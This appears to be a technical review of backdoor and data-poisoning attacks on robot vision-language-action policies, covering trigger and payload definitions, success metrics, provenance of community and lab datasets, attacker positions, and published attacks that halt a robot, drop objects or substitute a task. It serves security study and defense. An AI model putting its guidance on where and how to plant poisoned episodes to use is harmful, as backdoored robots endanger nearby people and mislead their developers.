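# Backdoors and Provenance Risks in Training Data for Robot Policies

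## How robots learn from demonstrations, and what a backdoor is

A robot policy is a model that maps what a robot senses, and usually an instruction in words, to the robot's next movements. Many current policies learn from demonstrations, also called episodes, which are recordings of a task from start to finish, usually with a person steering the robot. The most general of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a model that already handles pictures and text, then learns to produce actions through further training on demonstrations.

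Such a policy learns whatever its demonstrations contain. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The result may be a backdoor, a behavior that the model learns in training but shows only when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be an object on the table, a word in the instruction or the arm's starting position. The payload is what the robot does when the trigger is present. Without the trigger the robot works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The chip industry faced a similar threat earlier from hardware trojans, and its methods for testing chips and vetting suppliers are an obvious place to look for defenses.

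### From the operator's hands to a trained policy

Suppose a person uses a pair of robot arms to put a can of soup into a basket. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, built a station for recording such demonstrations for under $20,000. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy their joint angles. Fifty times a second, the computer stores images from four cameras and the joint positions of both pairs of arms. The images and follower positions make up the observation. The leader positions are the action because they help determine how much force the followers apply. When a gripper squeezes the can, the leader's joints run a little ahead of the follower's, and the motor controllers turn that gap into force. Each episode lasted 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 time steps, and 50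 episodes were enough for most tasks.

For a VLA, each episode also includes an instruction, such as "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket." Large collections add more text. In the robot data assembled for *Meituan-Robotics-0* (Meituan Robotics Team, 2026), every episode has an overall goal, labels for the subtask at each moment, a description of the scene and the name of the skill. A poisoned episode can differ from a clean one in any of these fields, or in the images and actions.

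The usual training method is behavior cloning: the policy learns to predict what the operator did next. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(o_t,\,\ell,\,a_{t:t+k})\,\in\,D} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+k} \mid o_t, \ell\right)$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ is the observation at time step $t$, and $\ell$ is the instruction. The operator's next $k$ actions from that step on are $a_{t:t+k}$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$. The expression after the logarithm is the probability that the policy assigns to the operator's actual actions. The loss is low when that probability is high at every recorded step. Policies differ in how they produce actions. OpenVLA, an early open-source VLA, divides each dimension of an action into 256 bins and predicts the bins one at a time, as a language model predicts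 words. Other models use flow matching to turn random noise into a smooth movement.

The loss doesn't account for whether the task was worth doing or who recorded it. Some developers add quality labels to the data. For *π0.7*, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) label each episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and where the robot made mistakes. They argue that without such labels, training on mixed recordings averages different strategies into a poor compromise. The labels help the model learn from bad demonstrations, but they are also part of the dataset and no more trustworthy than whoever wrote them.

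The $k$ actions in the loss form an action chunk, a short sequence that the policy predicts at once and the robot executes, in whole or in part, before looking again. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. They credited the smaller number of decisions per task, which gives errors fewer chances to build up. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, doubt that explanation. In their tests on 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from a slightly old observation did as well as one that executed chunks. They attribute part of the benefit to an averaging effect, since learning to predict at many different delays resembles training several policies at once. Nearly every large robot policy now uses chunks. At 50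 steps a second, a chunk of 100 actions is two seconds of motion, so a robot that runs the whole chunk could, in principle, act on a trigger for two seconds after seeing it once.

A VLA typically has two parts. In π0.7, a vision-language backbone with about 4 billion parameters reads the camera images and the instruction, and an "action expert" with 860 million parameters uses the backbone's internal activity to produce the chunk. Developers train such models in stages. Pretraining on a large, mixed dataset gives the model broad abilities, and fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set for a particular robot or task. Meituan's team pretrained its model on 147 million image-and-text samples and 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 types of robot, then adapted it with successful demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts.

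Fine-tuning sets can be tiny by comparison. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a VLA to a real arm with 200 clean demonstrations per task. One percent of 200 demonstrations is two recordings, while one percent of Meituan's robot corpus would be about 150 hours.

### What makes a behavior a backdoor

A backdoored policy meets two conditions. On clean inputs it behaves as an ordinary policy would, and on triggered inputs it does what the attacker wants. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, give a formal version for robots. With sets of acceptable runs in place of their single reference trajectory, it reads

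$$\Pr\left[\pi(x) \in S(x)\right] \ge 1-\sigma \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr\left[\pi(x \oplus \tau) \in B\right] \ge \gamma$$

In this formula, $x$ is a starting scene with its instruction, and $\pi(x)$ is the whole run when the policy $\pi$ controls the robot. $S(x)$ is the set of runs that complete the instructed task. Adding the trigger $\tau$ to the scene gives $x \oplus \tau$, and $B$ is the set of runs that count as a success for the attacker. The attacker will tolerate a failure rate of at most $\sigma$ on clean inputs and accept a success rate of at least $\gamma$ on triggered inputs. Untampered policies also fail sometimes, so $\sigma$ only has to be close to their usual failure rate.

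An attacker can plant such a behavior through data without changing the training method. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss on a poisoned dataset is a sum over the clean episodes plus a sum over the poisoned ones, so training on both amounts to learning two tasks at once, with the trigger as the feature that separates them. Some attacks need more than poisoned data, such as control over the training run or direct access to the model's weights, and a defender who only inspects data will not stop them.

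Two other attacks on VLAs can look like backdoors. In an adversarial attack, someone designs a disturbance that misleads an already trained model, such as a printed patch in the camera's view. A jailbreak, as *State Backdoor* (2026) describes it, tries to get past a model's safety training so that the robot carries out a command it should refuse. Both leave the training data alone and exploit weaknesses the model already has. A strange sticker on the table could be an adversarial patch or a backdoor trigger. The patch can mislead even a policy trained on clean data, while the trigger works because someone trained the policy to respond to it. Li and colleagues argue that backdoors suit an attacker who wants a long and specific sequence of movements, because training can add a behavior the model did not have.

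### Three rates, and a benchmark

The poisoning rate is the fraction of training episodes that are poisoned, $M/(N+M)$ for $M$ poisoned and $N$ clean episodes. The clean success rate is the share of ordinary tasks that the policy completes when no trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered runs in which the attack succeeds, though researchers disagree on what should count as success.

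In a hypothetical example, a robot is told to put the soup in the basket, but an attacker has trained its policy to put a mug on a tray instead whenever the trigger is in view. A tester runs the policy 100 times with the trigger present.

| Outcome | Runs | Success if any failure counts | Success if only the attacker's act counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug ends up on the tray | 34 | yes | yes |
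| The robot grips the mug and drops it | 38 | yes | no |
| The robot reaches for the mug and stalls | 15 | yes | no |
| The robot fumbles the soup can | 9 | yes | no |
| The soup ends up in the basket | 4 | no | no |

The same 100 runs give an attack success rate of 96% or 34%, depending on how $B$ is defined in the formula above. The rate is 96% if $B$ is every run outside $S(x)$, and 34% if $B$ is the runs that finish the attacker's task. Li and colleagues use a third measure for attacks meant to freeze the robot, which is the share of runs in which the arm stays still throughout.

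Experiments have found gaps of this size between how often a triggered robot fails its instructed task and how often it completes the attacker's. When Huang and colleagues re-ran an earlier attack at a 1% poisoning rate on one group of simulated tasks, the robot failed its instructed task in 94.2% of triggered runs but completed the attacker's in only 35.6%. When they tested their own attack on a real arm, the robot failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 triggered runs and completed the attacker's in 46.

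Counting any failure as a successful attack also includes failures that would have happened without the attack. The untampered version of that real arm completed only 62.5% of its normal tasks. In simulation, without any poisoning, OpenVLA failed almost a third of runs in which the trigger object was present, and a stronger variant failed about 6%. The failure rate can still be the right measure if the attacker only wants to stop the work, but it means little without the failure rate of an unpoisoned policy in the same triggered scenes. It also doesn't show that the attacker can steer the robot.

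Huang, Zhou and Li test their attacks mainly on LIBERO, the standard simulated benchmark for VLAs. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) describes it as 130 tasks for a simulated arm, each with 50 demonstrations. Attack studies mostly use four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The official protocol is 50 runs per task, or 2,000 in all, and several current models succeed in about 97% of them.

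That score is easier to reach than it looks. Grachev and colleagues built a controller with no trained policy that succeeds in 91.7% of runs. It looks up the recorded moments most similar to the current one and blends the action chunks that followed them. Trained models can do much worse when the scenes change. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models scoring over 90% on the standard version fell to 0% after changes to the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Under the perturbations that Grachev and colleagues used, the best model fell only from 97.7% to 85.5%, but another fell from 90.6% to 25.7%.

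A high clean success rate on LIBERO is weak evidence that poisoning did no damage elsewhere, and an attack success rate measured in the same scenes may not hold in a different room. Grachev and colleagues found that the movements of trained VLAs stay close to the demonstrations. If policies rely that heavily on stored examples, that would help explain why a handful of poisoned episodes can be enough to implant a backdoor, although Grachev and colleagues did not test poisoned data.

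### Why a robot is harder to check than a classifier

Much of the earlier research on backdoors concerns models that classify inputs, where mislabeling one picture doesn't affect the next, but a robot's mistakes change what it sees next. If the gripper closes a centimeter too far left, the can tips over, and the cameras now show a scene that no operator recorded. Zhao and colleagues describe how, when a robot threads a cable tie, an error of a few millimeters in the first grasp compounds in the second and exceeds ten millimeters by the time of the insertion. Policies that learn mostly from successful demonstrations get little guidance on how to recover from such errors.

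The same feedback also hinders the attacker. Huang and colleagues split triggered runs into stages and found that the robot almost always moved toward the trigger object, even under the weaker attacks. Those attacks mostly failed later, between lifting the object and setting it down. Completing a different task takes a long series of good movements, whereas a single bad one is enough to disrupt the original task, which largely explains why the two ways of counting success give different results.

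Robot demonstrations also have no single correct path to check against. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but a robot can move a can of soup to a basket along countless paths. In Zhao and colleagues' demonstrations, the point where one arm handed a piece of tape to the other was different each time, even though one person recorded them all. Zhou and colleagues accept that a robot dataset has no true trajectory in the usual sense, and use the recorded one as a substitute. A defender who sees an odd detour, in a recording or on a running robot, therefore has no correct path to compare it with. The detour could be an operator's habit, a mistake, or the start of a payload.

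A hardware trojan, the older form of this problem, is a malicious change to a chip that stays inactive until a rare condition occurs. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) describes it by the same two parts, a trigger that activates it and a payload that takes effect. Design houses, outside suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, vendors of design software and factories all contribute to modern chips, and any of them could insert a trojan. Because the trigger is rare, an infected chip can pass a normal functional test, much as a backdoored policy can pass LIBERO. Chip testers have an advantage, however, because a digital circuit has a specification that fixes the correct output for a given input and internal state. They sometimes also have a golden chip, known to be free of tampering, to compare against. A robot policy's closest equivalent to a specification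 is its demonstrations, which the attacker may have changed.

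## Where robot training data comes from and who can alter it

A small team can train a policy for one task on its own recordings. General-purpose VLAs need far more data, which their developers gather from university laboratories, companies, hobbyists, videos of people and simulators. Someone then converts the files to a common format, often rewrites the instructions, and decides how much of each source goes into training. Other people may fine-tune the finished model and put it on a robot. Somebody can change what the robot learns at each of these stages. Most stages leave some record, but developers keep it mainly to make training work, and it often doesn't show who made a change.

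### Laboratories and collection sites

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), the best-known open collection, pools 60 existing datasets from 34 research laboratories. It contains over a million episodes and covers 22 types of robot, and 21 institutions took part. In a laboratory, the person steering the robot can alter anything in the episodes they record, including the objects in view, the movement and the instruction. The project publishes a breakdown of the 60 datasets, so a user can trace suspicious data to its source dataset, which usually identifies a laboratory rather than a person.

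Companies and consortia now record on a much larger scale. *AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov et al., 2026) describes how Japan's AI Robot Association collected 80,809 hours of recordings with 56 Toyota robots at eight sites. The operators work from remote centers, where a server assigns their tasks and a private network connects them to the robots. Each robot saves its recordings to an attached drive. Staff swap the drive when it is full, and software uploads the files to a central store.

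In this system, an operator controls the robot's movement, and people at the site control the scene. Anyone who handles the drives or manages the data store could alter finished recordings. For each step of a task, the association records the instruction, the outcome, the site, the robot and an identifier linking the step to the rest of the run. Takanami and colleagues do not list the operator among these fields, although they mention dashboards that track operators' performance. Two sites supplied 91% of the episodes in the public release, so dishonest staff at one of them could affect a large share of it.

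The association's software rejects recordings with corrupted video, repeated camera frames or unusual durations, and people look at a random sample. The software also checks for movements that don't match the instruction. The developers added that check to catch mistakes, but it might also catch a crude payload.

Some developers get outside help with collecting demonstrations. *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes 34,500 demonstrations on a two-armed robot, recorded over two months with support from a company called Cortex AI. The collection rules it mentions limit failed attempts and idle time. These rules protect the quality of the recordings, but an operator could follow them and still record a poisoned episode.

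### Recordings from hobbyists

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs an open-source robotics project called LeRobot. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one supported arm at about €225. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* shows owners how to record episodes and upload them to the company's site. The project says it wants people to record "at home, at school, or anywhere" in Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets*, an appeal for more data.

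By September 2025, over 2,200 contributors had shared more than 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format. Hugging Face (2026) counted 26,991 robotics datasets on its site in 2025, up from 1,145 in 2024, which made robotics its largest category. Most hobbyist datasets are small. Those for two popular low-cost arms average about 15 episodes each, based on figures from Cadene and colleagues.

Model developers already train on these recordings. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) trained a small VLA on 22,900 episodes from 481 community datasets. Part of that data, 128 datasets from 55 contributors, is available as Hugging Face's *Community Dataset v1*. A newer batch, Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, has 791 datasets covering 46 types of robot. For MolmoAct2, Fang and colleagues selected 1,222 datasets from 377 users.

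| Collection | Episodes | Hours | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment (2023) | over 1 million | not given | 34 laboratories |
| SmolVLA training set (2025) | 22,900 | not given | LeRobot users, in 481 datasets |
| LeRobot community set, version 3 | 50,622 | 251.5 | 235 contributors |
| MolmoAct2 community set (2026) | 38,059 | 184 | 377 users |
| MolmoAct2 two-armed set (2026) | 34,500 | 720 | Project team with Cortex AI |
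| AIRoA MoMa 5k (2026) | 1,184,259 | 5,025 | Operators of 44 robots at five sites |

The last collection stores each step of a task as a separate episode, so its episode count looks large next to the others.

A hobbyist controls every part of an upload. The main record of its origin is the account name, which Hugging Face uses to organize the community collection. Each LeRobot dataset also has metadata files, which *RADAR* (2026) describes as containing the data layout, frame rate, instructions, episode lengths and summary statistics. A training program needs these to read the recordings, but they don't identify who operated the robot or show whether anyone edited the recording afterwards.

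Screening concentrates on files that would break or weaken training. For version 3, Hugging Face started with 851 datasets and removed those with missing videos or incompatible data types. The reasons it lists account for only 25 to 35 of the 60 datasets missing from the final collection. Fang and colleagues went further and used an automated quality score, accepting or rejecting each dataset based on its average score over three sampled episodes. The datasets they kept contain 31 episodes on average, so a poisoned episode could easily fall outside the sample. Even if it were sampled, it might score well if it showed a smooth, competent movement.

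### Human video and synthetic data

Robot recordings are expensive, so developers add videos of people doing similar tasks. *UniWAM* (2026), a model that predicts both future images and actions, was trained on roughly 10,000 hours of data, about half of which shows human hands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes other models that learn from web clips and YouTube tours. The people who film, upload or caption these videos can alter the images and text, but they have less direct control over the movements a robot will learn because ordinary video contains no robot commands. The record of where the videos came from may be only the name of a video dataset.

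Simulators and video generators can produce episodes without a person steering a robot. NVIDIA trained the first version of its humanoid model GR00T partly on 780,000 simulated episodes and 300,000 generated by a video model. An attacker who controls the simulator's objects, its scripts or the video model could change many episodes at once. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned generator can produce many poisoned training episodes. The policy then trains on the generator's output without training on the data that corrupted the generator.

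Simulated data can be easier for a defender to check than human demonstrations. With the original code, objects and random seed, a developer can in principle rerun the simulation and compare the results with the dataset, but nobody can repeat a human demonstration exactly.

### Conversion, relabeling and mixing

Laboratories store their recordings in different ways, so someone has to convert them before training. For their own models, O'Neill and colleagues chose one camera view from each dataset, resized the images and turned the actions into seven numbers describing the gripper's movement. They didn't align the coordinate systems, and some numbers stood for positions and others for speeds, so the same seven numbers could mean very different movements on different robots. A malicious change to a conversion script could go unnoticed among such differences and affect every episode the script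 converts.

Conversion also makes the data harder to check against the original recordings. The AI Robot Association's software reduces camera images from 30 a second to 10, compresses them and blurs people in some of the videos. A converted file will never match the raw recording bit for bit, so an auditor would have to rerun the conversion to check it. The association has released the software but keeps the raw recordings private, so outsiders can't do this.

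Hobbyists' instructions often need repair. Some datasets have placeholders such as "lerobot_test" instead of a description. Shukor and colleagues gave sample images and the existing text to a vision-language model, which wrote new instructions. They also renamed the cameras by hand, because the same name could mean a view from above in one dataset and a view from the wrist in another. Fang and colleagues relabeled their datasets with a larger model and increased the number of distinct instructions from 71,121 to 146,485.

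Relabeling could remove a trigger word that a contributor had put in an instruction. It could also preserve the word, since the relabeling model receives the original text. Whoever runs the relabeling can rewrite every instruction in the collection. A careful developer would keep both the old and new instructions, with the name and version of the model that produced the new ones.

Next, the developer decides how often each source appears in training. These choices can greatly increase the influence of a small dataset. For the policy that Takanami and colleagues published, each of 75 tasks supplied an equal share of the training examples. One task had 17 hours of recordings and another had 2,222, so an hour from the smaller task counted about 130 times as much as an hour from the larger one. The poisoning rate counts episodes and misses this effect. The poisoned share of the examples that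 the model actually sees is

$$q = \sum_d w_d\,p_d$$

where $w_d$ is the share of training examples that come from source $d$, and $p_d$ is the poisoned share of that source. Suppose an attacker poisoned 22 of the 2,187 episodes in the 17-hour task. That would be about 0.0005% of the 4 million episodes in the whole collection. If the poisoned episodes were of average length, they would make up about 0.013% of the examples seen in training, or 25 times as much.

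Hobbyist data also gets extra weight in MolmoAct2, where 184 hours of it supply 30% of the robot examples in pretraining, the same share as the 720 hours from the two-armed robot. By contrast, LeRobot recordings make up under 1% of the 2.87 million episodes in *RoboJEPA* (2026), a model that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change. A defender needs to know how heavily each data source is weighted, as well as which sources were used.

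Published totals are a poor substitute for a list of the recordings used to train a model. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports taking in 123,489 recordings from the RoboMIND 2.0 dataset, whose published total is more than 310,000. It also reports taking in 130,688 from ABC-130K, whose own page lists 130,703. *UniWAM* gives its robot data as 4,958 hours in a table and 4,363 hours in the text. The difference matches the 595 hours of one dataset that the text leaves out. Most of these discrepancies probably reflect different versions, filters and slips, and none suggests tampering. But an investigator who later found a poisoned episode in one of these datasets could not tell from the totals whether a given model had been trained on it.

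### What developers disclose

Commercial developers give even less detail. A large share of the papers in Kadam and Parsa's survey describe their training data in units that can't be compared, or don't quantify it at all. Physical Intelligence reported about 10,000 hours of its own recordings for π0, an early model, and added data from Open X-Embodiment. For a later version it reported only "tens of thousands of hours." Google described the data for Gemini Robotics as thousands of hours from one kind of two-armed robot, plus the data for its Gemini models. NVIDIA wrote a paper for the first GR00T model but documented the next three versions in release notes. Even a precise hour count doesn't identify the operators or contractors, or show how anyone checked their work.

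Fang and colleagues write that most developers of leading vision-language-action models (VLAs) keep their data, training methods and weights private, and that a few release only the weights. Their own release includes the complete training data. Shukor and colleagues also list every community dataset they used. The AI Robot Association released its model but not the 15,952 hours of recordings used to train it. Its public dataset of 5,025 hours is not a substitute, because it includes recordings made after the team had finalized the training set.

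During pretraining, the developer's staff have access to the data, the code and the weights. Fine-tuning repeats the process on a smaller scale, often at the company that will use the robot. One employee may record a large part of a fine-tuning set and so have unusual influence over the finished policy. During deployment, anyone who can replace the model file can change the robot's behavior. Several of the policies that Kadam and Parsa compare run on a separate computer and send their commands over a network, so that computer's administrator can also change the robot's behavior.

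Deployed robots also produce new training data. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) released 3,118 recordings of robots running seven trained policies, along with 600 human demonstrations. Each policy recording is labeled with the exact model that controlled the robot. If one of those models turned out to have a backdoor, users could find its recordings and remove them.

### Four attacker positions

These stages give an attacker four main ways in.

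Someone who contributes episodes has the narrowest access. They control only their own recordings and may not know whether a developer will use them. But contributing is easy, and an attack may need few poisoned episodes. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) disabled a robot on command after adding three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones. They estimate that matching that proportion in SmolVLA's original training set would take about 230 poisoned episodes, though they leave open whether the attack would work at that scale. Those episodes would fill about five of the set's datasets, at their average size. One contributor supplied 14 of the 128 datasets in the part of the training set that Hugging Face released separately.

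Hosts and converters handle recordings that other people made. Hugging Face lists 188 datasets under LeRobot's own account, including copies of ABC-130K and of DROID, a large collection from university laboratories. Volunteers have converted many other research datasets to LeRobot's format. Users of these copies depend on the person who made them and on the security of the account that hosts them. LeRobot lets developers stream data during training without downloading the full dataset. A developer who does so may have no saved copy to examine if the hosted files change later. An independent copy of the original is the best defense against a dishonest host.

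Comparing copies of a dataset can't reveal tampering by a labeler or collection contractor, because the original is already wrong. The robot did make the recorded movement, and the files may not have changed since. A contractor's operators can also produce many episodes with consistent equipment and technique, so their poisoned recordings may look less unusual than a stranger's upload. A labeler can change the instructions, success labels or boundaries between steps without altering the images or movements. If a model learns from quality scores, a labeler could also rate harmful behavior highly. Contracts and staff records would help an investigator, but public datasets rarely include them.

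The publisher of a pretrained model controls the entire training process and can deliver a backdoor without giving the user any poisoned data. The user may also inherit a backdoor that the publisher didn't know about. The AI Robot Association trained its model from π0.5, which Physical Intelligence built on the vision-language model PaliGemma. A company that fine-tunes the association's model therefore relies on at least three earlier rounds of training. NVIDIA distributes GR00T 1.7 through LeRobot, so users can adopt a large pretrained model as easily as a hobbyist's dataset.

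Some of these positions have close equivalents in the chip industry. A chip company can inspect a factory or a supplier of circuit blocks and hold it to a contract, and a robot developer could do much the same with a collection company or a model publisher. Vetting the 377 users behind MolmoAct2's community data would be far harder. Accrediting suppliers would help little there unless the developer gave up most of that data, along with the variety of homes, objects and cameras that made it attractive.

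### Evidence of real attacks

The evidence for poisoned robot data is experimental. Bühler and Schutera made their own recordings, poisoned a few of them and tested the result on their own robot. They cite a real-world example, Grok, a language model affected by malicious text that someone spread across the internet. That case shows that people will plant text to manipulate an AI model, but for a robot backdoor to work, a developer must also select the poisoned recordings for training, and the trigger must later appear in front of the robot.

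An attack on a public robot dataset could go unnoticed for a long time. Community collections are screened for broken files and poor demonstrations, and ordinary tests of the trained policy tend to miss a backdoor.

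## How poisoned demonstrations implant a triggered behavior

Poisoned recordings alone can plant a backdoor, because an episode containing a trigger doesn't contradict the clean ones. How many poisoned episodes an attacker needs is less clear. Published attacks have poisoned from one episode in 432 to one in ten, partly because their payloads range from opening a gripper to carrying out a second task.

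### Two tasks in one loss

If poisoned examples make up a share $\rho$ of the training data, the average behavior-cloning loss is

$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\right] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the robot's input, including the instruction, and $a$ is the recorded action chunk.

Suppose the instruction is to put the soup in the basket, but in 1% of the recordings the operator reaches for a mug instead. Without a trigger, the policy cannot tell the two cases apart. The loss is lowest when the policy gives the mug a probability of 1%, so the trained robot would reach for the mug occasionally, or never if it always takes the most likely action.

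If each poisoned recording also contains a trigger, its inputs differ from the clean ones, so the policy can give the mug a probability near 1 when the trigger is in view and near 0 otherwise. This minimizes both terms of the loss at once. The solution is the same whether the poisoning rate $\rho$ is 10% or 0.1%. The rate affects only how easily training finds it, because poisoned examples supply a fraction $\rho$ of the average weight update.

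Zhou and colleagues studied how a backdoored OpenVLA policy responded to its trigger, a box on the table. They examined the model's attention, the internal weighting that determines which parts of the input affect the output. When the box was in view, the backdoored model's attention shifted to it from the soup can named in the instruction, but an unpoisoned model showed no such shift. In one run where the attack failed, attention was split between the two objects at first, then drifted away from the box as the gripper approached the soup.

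Learning the normal tasks and the backdoor together causes some interference. Huang and colleagues compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples, which are the directions in which each would change the model's weights. In ordinary training at a 1% poisoning rate, the gradients conflicted 68% of the time. Clean examples interfered with learning the backdoor in 62% of cases, and poisoned examples interfered with learning the normal tasks in 56%. With 99 clean episodes for every poisoned one, the clean tasks usually have more influence on training. Li and colleagues found that the success of their attack rose early in training and then declined, probably because long training strengthens the influence of the clean data.

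### Stopping the robot

The easiest payload to teach is one that halts the task. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, a low-cost arm running SmolVLA had to pick up a toy brick and place it on a marked square. One operator recorded 400 episodes, 320 of which were used for training. The researchers made the poisoned episodes by editing clean ones on a computer. They added a trigger word to the instruction and replaced the operator's movements with one fixed arm position. An attacker could edit downloaded recordings the same way without owning a robot.

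| Poisoned episodes beside 320 clean ones | Task success without the trigger word | Task success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Each figure in the last column covers 90 runs, so successes fell from 25 to 6 and then to none. The trigger word alone lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate from 50% to 27.8%, presumably because it had seen no similar instructions in training. The effect of the poisoning is therefore the further drop from 27.8%.

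Bühler and Schutera also scored how closely each model's predicted actions matched 80 held-out demonstrations, with 1 marking the closest match among all the conditions they tested. With three poisoned episodes, the trigger word lowered the score from its normal level of about 0.94 to 0.17, as one would expect if the arm goes to the attacker's position and stays there. With one poisoned episode, the score remained at 0.94, and the arm still moved roughly as it should but no longer finished the task reliably.

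The three episodes clearly taught the payload. The single episode may have planted a weak version of it, or it may have made the model more prone to errors when the wording is odd. Testing a second unfamiliar word, absent from the poisoned data, could have distinguished these explanations, but the study tested only one word on one task.

### One wrong action

In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) chose a single action, opening the gripper while it holds something, as the payload. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 demonstrations from LIBERO's Spatial group and poisoned between 0.31% (about one episode) and 5% of the episodes.

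In testing, the trigger appeared once the robot had lifted an object to a set height, and the attack succeeded if the gripper then opened within 0.05 seconds of simulated time. Among runs in which the robot lifted the object, attacks with a visual trigger succeeded 98.67% to 99.83% of the time, with no clear drop at the lowest poisoning rate. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies kept at least 98.5% of the clean policy's success rate.

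One poisoned episode supplies about 60 training examples that pair the trigger with an open gripper. The 432 episodes contain 52,970 time steps, or about 123 each, and the attack changes roughly half the steps in a poisoned episode. The clean demonstrations already teach the policy to open the gripper, since they include letting go of objects. The poisoned episode probably only has to teach the policy to do this when the trigger appears.

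The backdoor also worked on tasks that were not used in fine-tuning. On LIBERO's Goal group, the visual trigger opened the gripper in 96.27% of the 134 runs that got far enough for the trigger to appear. Many tasks involve letting go of an object, so an attacker can use the same payload across them. *SilentDrift*, a related attack, gradually pushes the arm off course instead.

The attack did much worse on a real Franka arm, succeeding in 20% of 200 trials at a 4% poisoning rate. Li and colleagues also report 20% success in 200 trials for this attack, under its earlier name, TabVLA. The two teams share members and used the same base model, tasks and kind of arm, so this is probably one experiment reported twice.

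### A whole substituted task

Zhou and colleagues call their attack GoBA, short for goal-oriented backdoor attack. The instruction stays the same, but the robot picks up the trigger object and puts it where the attacker chose. Human operators recorded the poisoned demonstrations in the LIBERO simulator, as others had recorded the original ones.

At a 10% poisoning rate, π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of triggered runs and OpenVLA in 58.4%, averaged over four groups of tasks. Neither model's average success rate on clean runs fell. In another 37% of OpenVLA's triggered runs, the gripper touched the trigger object but didn't complete the task. OpenVLA evidently recognized the trigger in most runs but often failed to carry out the task. Its success also depended on how easy the trigger object was to grasp. With a knife, which operators had found hardest to grasp, OpenVLA completed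 the attacker's task in only 25.6% of runs and tried but failed in 59.0%.

Li and colleagues built an attack called BackdoorVLA and tested it on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. SpatialVLA has extra processing for depth and position, and π0-fast is a version of π0 that encodes actions differently. The trigger combined an object with a phrase in the instruction, and the payload was a long sequence of movements taken from the benchmark's data. At a 4% poisoning rate, the robot completed the sequence in an average of 58.4% of triggered runs, which happens to match GoBA's average on OpenVLA.

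The attack's success rate varied widely between tasks. It was 81.5% on LIBERO's Object group and 75.2% on Spatial, but only 28.1% on Long. Li and colleagues attribute the last figure to the variety of the long tasks, which a few poisoned demonstrations can't cover. The models' limits also play a part, since the backdoored SpatialVLA completed only 19% of the long tasks even without the trigger. On a real Franka arm, BackdoorVLA succeeded in half of the triggered runs, and the policy completed its task in 60% of the runs without the trigger.

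### The dispute over 1%

BackdoorVLA's success rate on OpenVLA was 61% at a 2% poisoning rate, 75% at 4% and 76% at 10%. GoBA's success rate depended more on the poisoning rate, falling from 84.9% at 10% to 66.5% at 2% and 22.9% at 1%.

The attack's success rate dropped at 1% because only half of the ten tasks had a poisoned demonstration, and the attack worked only on those. At 2%, every task had one. If the unpoisoned tasks had no successes, the robot completed the attacker's task in about 46% of triggered runs on the poisoned tasks, compared with 66.5% when all ten tasks had a poisoned demonstration. Poisoned demonstrations for one task seem to help the attack on another, but only if that other task has a poisoned demonstration too.

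In November 2026, Huang and colleagues tested both attacks in the same setup, with five of 500 episodes poisoned. They compared the results with those of their own attack, in which the attacker has access to the model's weights, runs the fine-tuning and hands over the finished policy. The table gives the share of triggered runs in which the robot completed the attacker's task, averaged over four LIBERO groups.

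| Model | GoBA | BackdoorVLA | Attacker who also controls training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7% | 10.6% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, its stronger variant | 17.2% | 16.8% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 13.3% | 17.9% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 13.9% | 16.6% | 80.3% |

The comparison probably makes the older attacks look somewhat weaker than they are. On OpenVLA-OFT, Huang's attack started from a policy already trained extensively on the clean tasks, whereas the older attacks started from the base model. The older attacks produced policies that were worse overall, with an average clean success rate of about 81%, against a published 97% for an untampered model. A policy that fails more often at ordinary tasks will probably also fail more often at the attacker's. Still, Zhou's own result at 1% was only 22.9%, so a large gap would likely remain in a fairer test.

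Huang and colleagues also tested how much the attack depends on controlling training and on tuning the trigger to the model's weights, using OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial group. The attack succeeded in 86.4% of runs with both, 20.4% with control over training but an ordinary trigger, and 68.8% with a tuned trigger but ordinary training on mixed data.

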